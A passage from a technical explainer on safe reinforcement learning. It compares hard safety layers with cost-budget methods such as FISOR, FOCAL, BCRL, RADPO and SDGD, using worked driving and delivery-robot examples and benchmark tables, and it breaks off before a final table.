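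The guarantee depends on the limits being right. Suppose a wet road cuts the guaranteed braking in the earlier zonotope example from 4 metres per second squared to 3.5. In the worst case, the car that the layer approved then needs 10.6 metres to stop but has only 10.1, so it hits the wall. This happens even though the computation is correct, because the model no longer encloses the real car's behaviour.

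Test runs on the same wet road could reveal the problem without anyone measuring the brakes, but simulated runs would not if the simulator also uses a braking force of 4. Calibration in simulation therefore depends on the model as much as set computation does, and it still leaves a small share of unsafe starts.

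## What zero tolerance costs, and what a budget changes

A safety layer can prevent every violation and still be useless, for example by never letting a car leave its parking space. The constraint itself is only one of several reasons policies give up reward for safety, and engineers can reduce the others without accepting more violations. A cost budget instead allows a limited amount of violation in exchange for reward.

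### Four sources of lost reward

The car is 15 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. It earns one point per metre and chooses an acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared for the next half second. We assume it carries out the current command exactly. This table adds one source of caution at a time and gives the highest acceleration still available.

| Source of caution added | Acceleration | Metres covered in half a second |
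|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5.63 |
| The constraint, with exact knowledge of the car | 0 | 5.00 |
| Only 4 m/s² of later braking is certain | −1.9 | 4.76 |
| The critic may be wrong by up to 0.5 | −2.7 | 4.66 |
| Executing the candidate with the lowest Q_h | −5 | 4.38 |

No method can recover the reward lost to the constraint itself. This loss depends on how strongly the constraint conflicts with the task. For example, a speed limit will always greatly reduce the reward of a robot rewarded for speed.

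The third row comes from planning for weak brakes. After half a second at acceleration a, the car is 10 − 0.125a metres from the wall and moving at 10 + 0.5a metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs (10 + 0.5a)²/8 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if a is at most about −1.9. The limit of −2.9 in the earlier example was stricter because there the disturbance could also weaken the present command. Planning for weak brakes also shrinks the feasible region, especially at high speed. At 20 metres per second the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. If the brakes then deliver their full 5, the car has given up this reward unnecessarily, but the layer could not have predicted that. Measuring the brakes more accurately recovers part of the loss.

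The margin against critic error has a similar effect, but its remedy is more data or a better network. The −2.7 in the table is the highest acceleration that is certain to pass a threshold of −0.5.

The last row reflects a design choice in FISOR, which executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h even when all 16 are safe. Taken to its extreme, this rule would make the car brake fully, stop 5 metres short of the wall and stay there, because no action has a lower Q_h than standing still. FISOR's candidates come from a policy trained for reward, which limits this caution. On a car-pushing task, Zheng and colleagues found that drawing more candidates made the policy more conservative but had little effect on whether it met the safety limit.

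This rule is harder to justify because the benchmark's constraint function equals −1 in every state without cost, so the exact Q_h of every safe action is also −1. Differences in predicted Q_h between safe candidates must come from network errors or from the lopsided regression, which stops short of the true minimum and so still reflects the recorded drivers' usual outcomes. FOCAL avoids this problem by choosing the safe candidate with the highest predicted reward, but this relies more on the reward critic and on correctly classifying candidates as safe.

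### Why zero expected cost is a poor learned test

A cost budget of zero also rules out violations in exact arithmetic, but it makes a poor test once a network estimates the total.

The lowest achievable future cost is zero in every feasible state, so the correct value for these states always lies at the threshold. Zheng and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 in a small navigation example. If the network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, a test with that tolerance would reject 49 percent of feasible states, however far they are from danger. The same errors in the car's safety value would change the result only within roughly ten centimetres of the boundary.

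Raising the tolerance to 0.1 would accept nearly all feasible states but also some infeasible ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single unavoidable violation counted as 1 adds less than 0.1 to the total if it is 230 or more steps ahead.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's safety value with estimated cumulative cost in 2024, the effect varied widely between tasks. The table gives normalised reward and cost on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

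| Task | Safety value (reward / cost) | Cumulative cost (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.73 / 0.14 | −0.33 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 / 0.00 | −0.21 / 0.26 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 / 0.55 | −0.11 / 5.12 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 2.16 |
| BallCircle | 0.34 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.81 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.14 |

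On CarRun, the version with cumulative cost had no violations, but its reward was −0.33, which means it earned less than the worst recorded episode. The version with the safety value had a reward of 0.73.

Cost rose on six of the eight tasks, so rejecting more states did not make the policy safer overall. One likely reason is that FISOR ignores reward in states it classifies as infeasible and ranks actions only by predicted harm. If such a state is actually feasible, every safe action has a true cost of zero, so any differences in their predicted harm are network error. The policy then learns to prefer arbitrary actions in states where it could have made progress safely.

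### Budget methods within the limit

On six of the 26 tasks in the 2024 comparison, FISOR earned less reward than at least one budget method that also stayed within the limit. The next table shows those six tasks, along with FOCAL's results from November 2026 under the same limits. COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to meet a cost limit.

| Task | Best budget method in 2024 (reward / cost) | FISOR | FOCAL |
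|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | CDT, 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | CDT, 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| BallRun | CDT, 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
| CarRun | COptiDICE, 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| DroneRun | CDT, 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| CarCircle | TREBI, 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.00 |

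The benchmark ranks policies by reward once their average cost is within the limit, so a method that aims for zero violations gets no credit for the budget it leaves unused. On the ant task, CDT earned 0.09 more reward than FISOR but exceeded the speed limit in about nine steps per episode, while FISOR's measured cost was zero. If the cost limit were zero, CDT would fail on this task, and only COptiDICE's win on CarRun would remain.

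Unused budget does not fully explain FISOR's lower reward. On CarRun and DroneRun, FISOR had both lower reward and higher cost than the budget method, so it was not giving up reward for extra safety. On CarCircle, FOCAL reached a reward of 0.71 with no measured cost, so neither the constraint nor the recordings limited FISOR to 0.40. The two methods differ in their policies, training losses and selection rules, and the comparison does not show which of these lowered FISOR's reward.

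On the swimmer, the reward gap between zero-violation and budget methods remained large. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports a reward of −0.04 for FISOR and 0.13 for FOCAL, both with zero cost. LSPC, a budget method that generates actions with a variational autoencoder, had a reward of 0.62 and a normalised cost of 0.62. But its cost had a standard deviation of 1.07 over three training runs, so at least one run exceeded the limit. Two runs with no cost and one with a cost of 1.86 would produce these figures, so it is unclear whether the extra reward requires any violations.

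### A safe action set for every remaining budget

Lagrangian methods, the usual way to enforce a budget, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. The policy, its critics and the weight then all change together, which can make training unstable. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, instead carry the idea of a safe action set over to budgets. Let Q_c(s, a) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s, and let V_c(s) be its minimum over actions. If δ is the remaining budget, the safe action set is

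{a : Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ}

This set contains at least one action whenever V_c(s) ≤ δ. Q_c and V_c don't depend on the reward or the policy being trained, so both can be learned in advance. The policy receives δ as an input, so it can select safer actions as the budget runs out. When δ = 0, the set contains only actions after which all further cost can be avoided, as under a hard constraint.

After a step with cost c, the remaining budget becomes

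δ′ = (δ − c)/γ

The budget applies to discounted costs, so a cost one step later counts only γ times as much. Dividing the remaining budget by γ restates it with discounting starting from the new step. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the budget is 2 and each violation costs 1.

| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.26 |

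Another violation would exceed the budget until it has grown back to 1, which takes 13 steps without cost. Because it grows back, a discounted budget does not cap the number of violations. In this example, a policy could violate the constraint once every seven steps forever, at a total discounted cost of 1.92.

If the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, this bookkeeping is exact. An allowed action satisfies c + γ·V_c(s′) ≤ δ, and rearranging gives V_c(s′) ≤ δ′, so the next state also has an allowed action. The total discounted cost up to any step equals the initial budget minus the discounted remainder. The remainder is never negative, so the total never exceeds the initial budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove the converse, that every deterministic policy within the budget uses only allowed actions, so the mask rules out none of these policies.

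### Why random outcomes break exact tracking

Suppose a driver can take a shortcut over a bridge that is icy half the time. Driving onto the bridge has no immediate cost. If the bridge is icy, even the most careful driving leads to an expected future cost of 4, but if it is dry, the driver can avoid all cost. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a Q_c of 0.9·(½·4 + ½·0) = 1.8, so a budget of 1.8 is just enough to allow it.

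| Bridge | Lowest expected future cost | Budget under exact tracking | Budget under the replacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dry | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Exact tracking leaves a budget of 1.8/0.9 = 2 in both cases. On ice, no action fits the budget, because even the most careful driving has a cost of 4. On a dry bridge, the driver may use the full 2 on something else. The expected cost can then reach 0.9·(½·4 + ½·2) = 2.7, above the original 1.8, even though the driver stayed within the remaining budget whenever possible.

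Brahmanage and Kumar replace exact tracking with what they call soft budget tracking:

δ′ = V_c(s′) + (δ − Q_c(s, a))/γ

The first term gives each next state the minimum budget it needs, and the second passes on any surplus left by the action. In the example there is no surplus, so the driver gets a budget of 4 on ice and 0 on a dry bridge, with an expected discounted cost of 1.8. The starting budget follows the same principle, so dangerous starting states get more than easy ones. In deterministic problems, the new rule reduces to the old one.

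They prove that any policy restricted to the resulting action sets always has an allowed action and keeps its expected discounted cost within the budget, provided the budget covers the average V_c of the starting states. The guarantee does not cover single episodes. Half of the trips over the bridge still cost 4 on average, and an unlucky outcome even raises the remaining budget. A hard constraint that counts ice as a possible disturbance would forbid crossing the bridge.

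Soft tracking can also exclude policies that meet the budget. With a budget of 2.7 instead of 1.8, the surplus is 1, and the driver gets 5 on ice and 1 on a dry bridge. A plan that uses 2 on a dry bridge and only the minimum of 4 on ice would also use 2.7 on average. Soft tracking forbids this plan because the rule gives every next state the same surplus, regardless of where it would earn the most reward.

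### Results on 38 tasks and in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar train their method, BCRL, by first learning Q_c and V_c from recordings, using the same kind of asymmetric regression as FISOR. They then pair each recorded step with a random budget of at least Q_c(s, a) and train a reward critic and a policy on these pairs. This uses every recording, and the policy is never trained on an action with a budget too small for it. BCRL has no explicit check at run time. The theorem covers policies that choose only allowed actions, but the trained network only tends to choose them. A diffusion policy could use Q_c as an actual mask by discarding candidate actions with Q_c above δ.

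In a small grid world with a known model, the paper's rule and the exact optimum both stayed within the budget. The rule earned slightly less reward, and the difference shrank as movements became less random. The table gives averages on the DSRL benchmark, using DSRL's own budgets, which are two to eight times those in the FISOR and FOCAL evaluations. CAPS switches between several policies as the remaining budget changes.

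| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL kept its average cost within the budget on all 38 tasks and had the highest reward of any method within the budget on 16 of them. Its lead was largest in driving, where its reward was 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the next best method within the budget.

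These results depend on the tracking rule and regression settings chosen for each group of tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar report exact tracking for MetaDrive, which they describe as deterministic, and soft tracking elsewhere. With exact critics and deterministic dynamics the two rules would be identical, but on MetaDrive soft tracking earned 0.48 and exact tracking 0.69. Either the learned critics are noticeably wrong or the driving tasks are not deterministic given what the policy observes. On BallRun, changing the reward critic's regression setting from 0.5 to 0.6 raised the normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.30.

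With a remaining budget of 15 or more, the learned critic allows almost every recorded action on most tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar present this as evidence that their set is not too cautious. It also means the mask does little until most of a typical budget is gone.

A policy with zero cost satisfies every budget, so zero-violation and budget methods can be roughly compared across papers. FOCAL had zero measured cost on ten tasks that BCRL also attempted.

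| Task | FOCAL reward at zero cost | BCRL (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.62 |
| Hopper velocity | 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| AntRun | 0.34 | 0.68 / 0.95 |
| BallRun | 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| CarRun | 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| BallCircle | 0.55 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| CarCircle | 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
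| DroneCircle | 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.52 |

Each method earned more reward on five of the ten tasks. The methods differ in far more than how they treat constraint violations, so the table does not isolate the effect of a budget. It does show that on half of the tasks, the choice of learning method mattered more than permission to violate the constraint dozens of times per episode.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, about 125,000 recorded voyages by tankers and cargo ships. A simulated ship received a reward for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each step within 555 metres of another vessel. The other ships followed their recorded routes and did not react to it. In the most crowded fifth of the scenarios, human captains were this close to another vessel in 30 percent of steps.

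| Method | Steps within 555 metres | Voyages completed |
|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC, another budget method | 11% | 0% |

The methods that kept ships farther apart completed fewer voyages, and the one that kept them farthest apart completed none. Ships can come within 555 metres of each other without being about to collide, and a rule that forbade this entirely would probably close the strait to most traffic.

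### RADPO: predicted risk with a budget multiplier

RADPO, published in October 2026, trains a diffusion policy online and has no safe action set at all. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, instead subtract a penalty from the reward when a violation seems likely soon. They measure this risk as the expected value of γ_c^k, where k is the number of steps until the first violation and an episode without violations counts as zero. The recursion is

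V_reach(s) = 1 if the present step violates the constraint, and otherwise γ_c times the expected V_reach(s′)

With their γ_c of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.35, the same as a 35 percent chance of an immediate violation. The value describes the policy's current behaviour rather than the best available behaviour, so it does not show whether a state is feasible. The car at 15 metres has a high V_reach if its policy usually accelerates, even though braking would prevent a violation. The critic learns from stored experience, so its estimates reflect a mixture of the current policy and older ones.

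Training replaces the reward r with r − β·λ·V_reach(s′), where β is fixed and λ is a multiplier that adjusts to the budget d:

λ ← λ + η·(Ĵ − d)/d, kept between 0 and 10

Ĵ is the average total cost of recent training episodes, and d is 25. An average of 50 raises λ by η, and an average of 20 lowers it by a fifth of η. With β = 1.5 and λ = 1, a certain violation ten steps ahead lowers the reward by 0.52. The diffusion policy learns from 32 candidate actions per state, each weighted by its predicted penalised reward, much as FISOR weights its denoising loss. At run time, RADPO executes the candidate with the highest predicted penalised reward, without a separate safety check.

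The repeated penalty also depends on violations after the first. Simsir and colleagues prove that the accumulated V_reach lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ_c/γ) times the discounted number of future violating steps. With their settings, the upper factor is 11. A policy that violates the constraint at every step is at the lower end of this range. An isolated violation after a long safe stretch is near the upper end, because many earlier steps also carry a penalty for it. RADPO therefore penalises an isolated contact with an obstacle much more heavily than one more step of continuous speeding.

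Their bound on cost concerns the average of Ĵ over N updates of the multiplier. As long as λ never has to be cut off at its maximum of 10, this average is at most

d + d·(10 − λ₀)/(η·N)

where λ₀ is the starting value. The proof uses no property of the policy. Costs above the budget push λ up, so if λ has not yet reached its maximum, the excess so far must have been limited. On most velocity tasks, η is 0.01 or less and training lasts one million steps. If every episode runs for its full 1,000 steps, there are at most 1,000 updates, and the bound at the end of training is no lower than 50, twice the budget. The bound also averages over many successive policies and gives no guarantee for the final one. Nor does it limit the cost of a single episode.

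Simsir and colleagues tested RADPO on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with six training runs each:

- On the two tasks that require driving in a circle between walls, it had a higher average return and a lower average cost than every baseline.
- On the two tasks with goals and hazards, it had the highest average return.
- On the velocity tasks for HalfCheetah, the humanoid, the swimmer and the two-legged walker, no baseline had both a higher return and a lower cost.
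- On the ant and hopper velocity tasks, some baselines did better.

One of the baselines, RESPO, aims for zero cost, while the others are allowed a cost of up to 25. As in the offline benchmarks, comparing returns puts RESPO at a disadvantage because it leaves this budget unused.

The predicted risk helped on a car task with hazards, where replacing it with a conventional estimate of cumulative cost reduced the return and increased violations. On HalfCheetah, the predicted risk produced the lowest cost but also reduced the return. Simsir and colleagues expect the method to help most when a robot can predict and avoid a violation, and less when safety directly conflicts with reward. The method also needs tuning for each task. The published β ranges from 0.025 for the swimmer to 2.4 for the humanoid, and on one navigation task, setting β too high prevented the policy from learning at all.

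### Which costs can have a budget

Zheng and colleagues object to budgets because any positive limit allows some violations, which they consider unacceptable in safety-critical industry. They also found budgets hard to use. When they varied the limit on three tasks, most budget methods were highly sensitive to it, and a smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost. Lowering the budget therefore does not reliably make a policy safer.

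Their objection is convincing for collisions with people but much weaker for many of the costs in these benchmarks. A step slightly above a speed limit, a little brake wear or a late delivery does limited harm, so a hard constraint reduces reward to prevent something the machine's owner would gladly accept.

For rare disasters, one could set a very small budget instead of zero. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a crash, so a budget of one in a million allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per episode. Some such tolerance is unavoidable when disturbances have no upper limit. But a learned critic cannot distinguish an expected cost of one in a million from zero, for the same reason that the zero-cost test fails. Confirming the figure by experiment with 95 percent confidence would take about three million runs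 without a crash. The budget is a reasonable goal, but the layer still needs a model-based check to come close to meeting it.

Many machines have both kinds of cost. A layer could allow only actions that satisfy Q_h ≤ 0 for collisions and Q_c ≤ δ for brake wear. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs in this way, by intersecting the separate safe sets. But the intersection can be empty even when each set contains an action, because each critic's values are based on the assumption that the policy will minimise only that critic's cost.

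Suppose, for example, that the car at 15 metres has a wear budget of 0.5 and that a full stop uses 1. The wear critic predicts zero wear, because a car that never brakes causes none, and the collision critic allows the car to hold its speed for half a second. The car is then 10 metres from the wall and can avoid it only by braking fully, which would exceed the wear budget. The designer can prevent this by computing Q_c only over policies that never violate the hard constraint. The lowest possible wear from 15 metres is then above zero, and if it exceeds 0.5, the layer can report before the car sets off that the budget is too small.

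## How a reward critic that ignores the constraint misleads the policy

The wear critic in the previous example gave a misleading value because it assumed that the car would never brake, when the collision constraint requires it to brake at some point. A reward critic can fail in the same way if it is constraint-agnostic, meaning that its training counts reward from future actions that the safety layer will forbid. Such a critic can lead the policy into states where the policy cannot get that reward. The policy stays safe but earns less than it could.

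### A two-step example

A delivery robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches the edge of a busy road with a parcel worth 10 points on the far side. It cannot cross safely, so the only permitted action there is to wait, which earns nothing. If it turns right, it reaches a parcel worth 6 points that it can collect safely. The turns earn nothing, the episode ends after the second action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

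| First action | Best second action | Best permitted second action | Constraint-agnostic value | Value counting only permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The mask permits both turns because the robot can stay safe after either one. The policy turns left because the reward critic, which ignores the constraint, gives that turn a higher value. At the road, the mask blocks the crossing, so the robot waits there, never close to a violation but earning no reward.

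This ranking error results in low reward and no constraint violations, as ordinary conservatism does. A smaller safety margin or a more accurate safety critic would not help, because the mask in this example is already exact.

The remedy is to change the critic's backup, the step that passes value from the next state to the present one. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) moves the estimate for a recorded step towards

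r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken only over the safe actions a′ in s′

A small hand-built decision problem illustrates the effect. Ordinary Q-learning chooses a path that has a return of 3 but passes through an unsafe state. If a safety check blocks that path only when the policy acts, the policy has already committed to a branch where the best remaining return is 1. With a backup restricted to safe actions, the policy takes a different branch from the start and earns 2.

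The restriction applies only to the next action, so the corrected critic still gives the crossing a value of 10 at the roadside, and the controller still needs the mask. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) makes the same point and states that the restricted backup yields the optimal action values for the constrained problem.

In longer episodes, the ranking error can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the robot at the roadside can keep waiting or return to the junction, and the episode ends only when it collects a parcel. The constraint-agnostic critic gives waiting a value of 0.9·10 = 9, because its backup includes the crossing at the next step. Returning has a value of 0.9·9 = 8.1, so the robot waits forever. With the restricted backup, returning has a value of 0.9·5.4 = 4.86 and waiting has a value of 0.9·4.86 ≈ 4.37, so the robot turns back.

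The error does no harm when the critic overestimates all permitted actions by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. This may be roughly what happens in the velocity tasks, where a robot can earn a little extra reward by speeding from almost any state. The error matters more when the forbidden reward is only in certain places, such as behind a hazard.

### FISOR's reward critic

FISOR applies its mask when it weights actions for policy training, but not when it trains the reward critic. Zheng and colleagues train Q_r towards r + γV_r(s′) on all the recorded data. They fit V_r with an asymmetric regression that leans towards the highest values among the recorded actions, including forbidden ones.

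Suppose half of the recorded robots at the roadside crossed and half waited. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.9, V_r at the roadside is 9, so turning left has a value of 8.1 and turning right has a value of 5.4. Both turns pass the mask, and if the recordings contain them equally often, FISOR's exponential weights favour left by a factor of about 3,300. Executing the candidate with the lowest Q_h does not correct this, because both turns are equally safe.

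The error depends on how many of the recorded robots crossed the road. If fewer than one in seven robots at the roadside had crossed, V_r there would be below 6 and the critic would rate going right higher. If none had crossed, the forbidden reward would not affect the critic. Forbidden rewards can therefore affect critics trained on DSRL's mixed recordings.

FOCAL, the later method that replaces FISOR's diffusion model with a one-step policy, has the same weakness. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* trains FOCAL's reward critic with the same unrestricted backup and uses feasibility masks only to train the policy. At run time, FOCAL executes the safe candidate with the highest Q_r, which at the junction is the left turn. But FOCAL earned far more reward than FISOR on the hopper, so the unrestricted backup alone is unlikely to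 explain FISOR's low score there.

### What FISOR's proof assumes

Zheng and colleagues use a lemma to justify training the critics separately. According to the lemma, a policy that maximises the expected optimal advantage A_r* in every state also maximises the expected return, and a policy that uses only actions with Q_h ≤ 0 satisfies the constraint. FISOR then combines the two objectives by maximising A_r* over the safe actions.

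The proof defines the optimal advantage A_r* relative to the policy that has the highest expected return when no constraint applies. The training procedure estimates this advantage from both forbidden and permitted actions. In the example, the unconstrained policy turns left and crosses, for a return of 9.

Next, the proof uses a standard identity. The return of any policy equals the return of the reference policy plus the discounted sum of the advantages along the new policy's own path. This is correct, and it gives the right return for both routes:

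| Route | Advantage at the junction | Advantage at the second step | Discounted sum | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then wait | 0 | −10 | −9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Right, then collect | −3.6 | 0 | −3.6 | 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 |

The problem is in the step from single states to whole paths. Zheng and colleagues argue that a policy with the highest expected advantage in every state also has the highest total over the states it visits. This is true without a constraint, because the highest advantage in every state is zero. A policy that always achieves zero has a total of zero, and no policy can do better.

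With the mask, the best permitted advantage at the roadside is −10, so the total now depends on which states a policy visits. Turning left has the higher advantage at the junction, 0 against −3.6, but it leads to the roadside, where the policy takes the large loss. The proof does not cover this case, so it does not establish that FISOR's combined objective finds the best safe policy. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions can also rule out the zero-advantage action, which creates a similar gap.

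If the values are exact and the system starts in the feasible region, the safety claim still holds because any sequence of safe actions keeps the system there. The objective for infeasible states also avoids the problem, because the safety critic assumes that later actions will minimise the worst violation, and in those states the policy aims to do the same.

The same argument works for reward if the reference is the best *safe* policy. The highest advantage among permitted actions is then zero in every feasible state, so always choosing an action with that advantage gives the best safe return. In the example, left has an advantage of −5.4 and right has 0. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to keep an offline policy close to its data, also states that a pretrained reward critic that is optimal without the constraint cannot be used directly. It updates its critic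 while the policy adapts to the safety constraint.

### Critics that learn through the safety layer

If a robot trains with its safety layer switched on, its returns include the effect of the mask. When it turns left and the layer blocks the crossing, the episode ends with no reward. A critic that averages such returns lowers its value estimate for turning left towards zero without needing a special backup.

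*FAITH* trains its task policy this way. It points out that a fixed policy can be suboptimal after filtering, because a filter that makes the smallest correction at each step ignores long-term reward. Its optimality result comes from Oh and colleagues and requires a perfect filter, but FAITH's filter is a learned approximation.

In simulation, FAITH's humanoid avoided violations in 99.95 percent of walking tests while keeping 97 percent of the unfiltered return. The four methods compared with FAITH use a multiplier, alternating updates, a penalty or a barrier function. The comparison does not include FAITH's task policy trained without the filter and filtered afterwards, so it does not show how much the policy gained by training with the filter.

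The training code has to pass the policy's proposed next action through the safety layer before the critic's target evaluates it, even if the replay buffer already records executed actions. The robot never executes actions that cross the constraint boundary, so the replay data contain no outcomes for such actions. If the target evaluates one, it relies on an extrapolated value, which may be far too high.

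Offline recordings also contain executed actions, but the drivers usually had no such layer. FISOR's backup would avoid the ranking error if the recordings came from a machine with exactly the same layer, because they would then contain no forbidden actions. The error can return if the layer later changes. For example, if a designer adds a margin that forbids collecting the parcel on the right, a critic trained with the old layer still gives that turn a value of 5.4.

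A policy that only imitates recorded actions can make the same mistake without a critic. If most demonstrators turned left and crossed, the masked policy will usually turn left and wait, because the mask blocks the crossing but not the left turn, which was useful only for crossing.

### Cost drift during generation

Reward guidance causes a different problem in planners that generate a whole sequence of states and actions. At each denoising step, the gradient of a reward predictor moves the plan towards higher return. If faster or riskier plans have higher returns, guidance also raises the plan's constraint cost. Unlike the ranking error, this increase can cause constraint violations.

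Suppose that at some stage of sampling, making a plan 1 metre per second faster raises its return by 2 and its cost by 3. A guidance step that adds 0.1 metres per second then raises the return by 0.2 and the cost by 0.3. Twenty such steps raise the cost by 6, enough to take a plan from a cost of 6 to 12 when the budget is 10.

In general, cost drift occurs wherever the gradients of reward and cost point in similar directions. An accurate reward predictor does not prevent it, since the faster plans do earn more reward. A restricted backup does not prevent it either, because the corrected critic still gives the forbidden crossing a value of 10.

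Many planners counter the drift with the gradient of a cost predictor, but the predictor's estimates can be poor on noisy plans. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a low and unstable correlation between predicted and true cumulative cost on several DSRL tasks. One reason is that an early sample is mostly noise and could still become a low-cost or a high-cost plan, so even an ideal predictor could give only the average cost of the possible plans.

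*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* finds that guiding denoising directly with reward minus weighted cost destabilises both sampling and training. It attributes this to the objective's irregular, non-convex shape. Its method, ALGD, adds a term that makes the objective locally convex without changing the distribution of optimal policies.

### Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion

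Chen and colleagues published Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD) in May 2026. It gives the cost budget and the reward different roles. The budget determines which plans the sampler should produce, and the reward ranks the plans within that group. For a plan τ with return R(τ), cumulative cost C(τ) and budget l, the target distribution is proportional to

p_β(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λ·R(τ))

Here p_β is the distribution of recorded trajectories, the middle factor is 1 for plans within the budget and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the preference for reward. The middle factor is flat except for a jump at the budget, so it gives the sampler no useful gradient.

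SDGD therefore supplies the budget as an input to the diffusion model. During training, the model learns which recorded trajectories satisfy which budgets, and also learns to denoise without a budget. At run time, it computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

score = (1 + w)·score with budget − w·score without budget + λ·∇R

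The score points towards more probable plans. Suppose its component for a plan's speed is +0.5 without a budget and −1 with one. At w = 2, the first two terms give 3·(−1) − 2·0.5 = −4, which pushes towards slower plans much more strongly than −1 alone. The last term adds the gradient of a learned reward predictor. The sampler never differentiates a cost predictor, and the user can change the budget without retraining.

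Cost conditioning also reduces the ranking error within a plan. Given a budget that the crossing would exceed, the model should rarely generate "left, then cross", which leaves "left, then wait" and "right, then collect" as the complete plans. But the reward predictor also evaluates partly generated plans. If 80 percent of the recorded robots that turned left went on to cross, an early sample that leans left has an expected return of 7.2, compared with 5.4 for one that leans right. Reward guidance may then favour left before the second action is clear.

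### Relabelled rewards and the alignment condition

Chen and colleagues counter cost drift by training the reward predictor on modified returns. The controller executes only the first f steps of a plan before it plans again. If any of those steps has a cost, the method subtracts a large penalty from the plan's return. It does not penalize later costs, because replanning may still avoid them.

The penalty is large enough that every plan without an early cost ranks above every plan with one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and a plan has 20 steps, the highest possible return is 18.2, so the penalty must exceed that.

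A plan can be unsafe even if its first step has no cost. The car that accelerates fully from 15 metres has no cost in the first half second, but it can no longer avoid the wall. If the controller executes one half-second step at a time, relabelling leaves this plan's return unchanged. The same problem occurs in the roadside example. With f = 1, the plan "left, then cross" keeps its full return because the turn has no cost. With f = 2, the plan receives the penalty, and the predictor steers samples to the right.

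Chen and colleagues analyse the effect by comparing three runs that start from the same noise. One uses only cost conditioning, one adds ordinary reward guidance, and one adds guidance from the relabelled predictor. They define cost drift as the increase in the final plan's cost relative to the first run. To first order, relabelling changes the drift by

η · r_us · A_f

where η is the effective strength of the guidance, r_us is the penalty written as a negative number, and A_f measures alignment. A_f is positive when changes that make an early cost more likely also raise the plan's total cost, accumulated over the denoising steps. If A_f is at least some Γ > 0 with probability 1 − δ, then with the same probability relabelling lowers the final cost by at least η·|r_us|·Γ, less an approximation error.

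The alignment condition can fail when avoiding a small cost now leads to a larger one later. For example, a car might swerve around a cone and end up facing a barrier. The result also compares relabelled guidance only with ordinary guidance, so the relabelled plan may still exceed the budget. And it assumes that guidance is a small disturbance, but the penalty is deliberately large, so the approximation error could be considerable.

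### Experiments with decoupled guidance

In an ablation, strengthening reward guidance without relabelling the returns raised the reward but pushed the cost over the limit. With relabelling, the cost stayed within the limit, and longer prefixes made the policy more cautious. This comparison is a direct test of relabelling as a remedy for cost drift, because only the reward predictor's training target changes.

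The balance between the two kinds of guidance still matters. This table gives normalised reward and cost on the MetaDrive driving tasks for the weakest and strongest reward guidance that Chen and colleagues tried.

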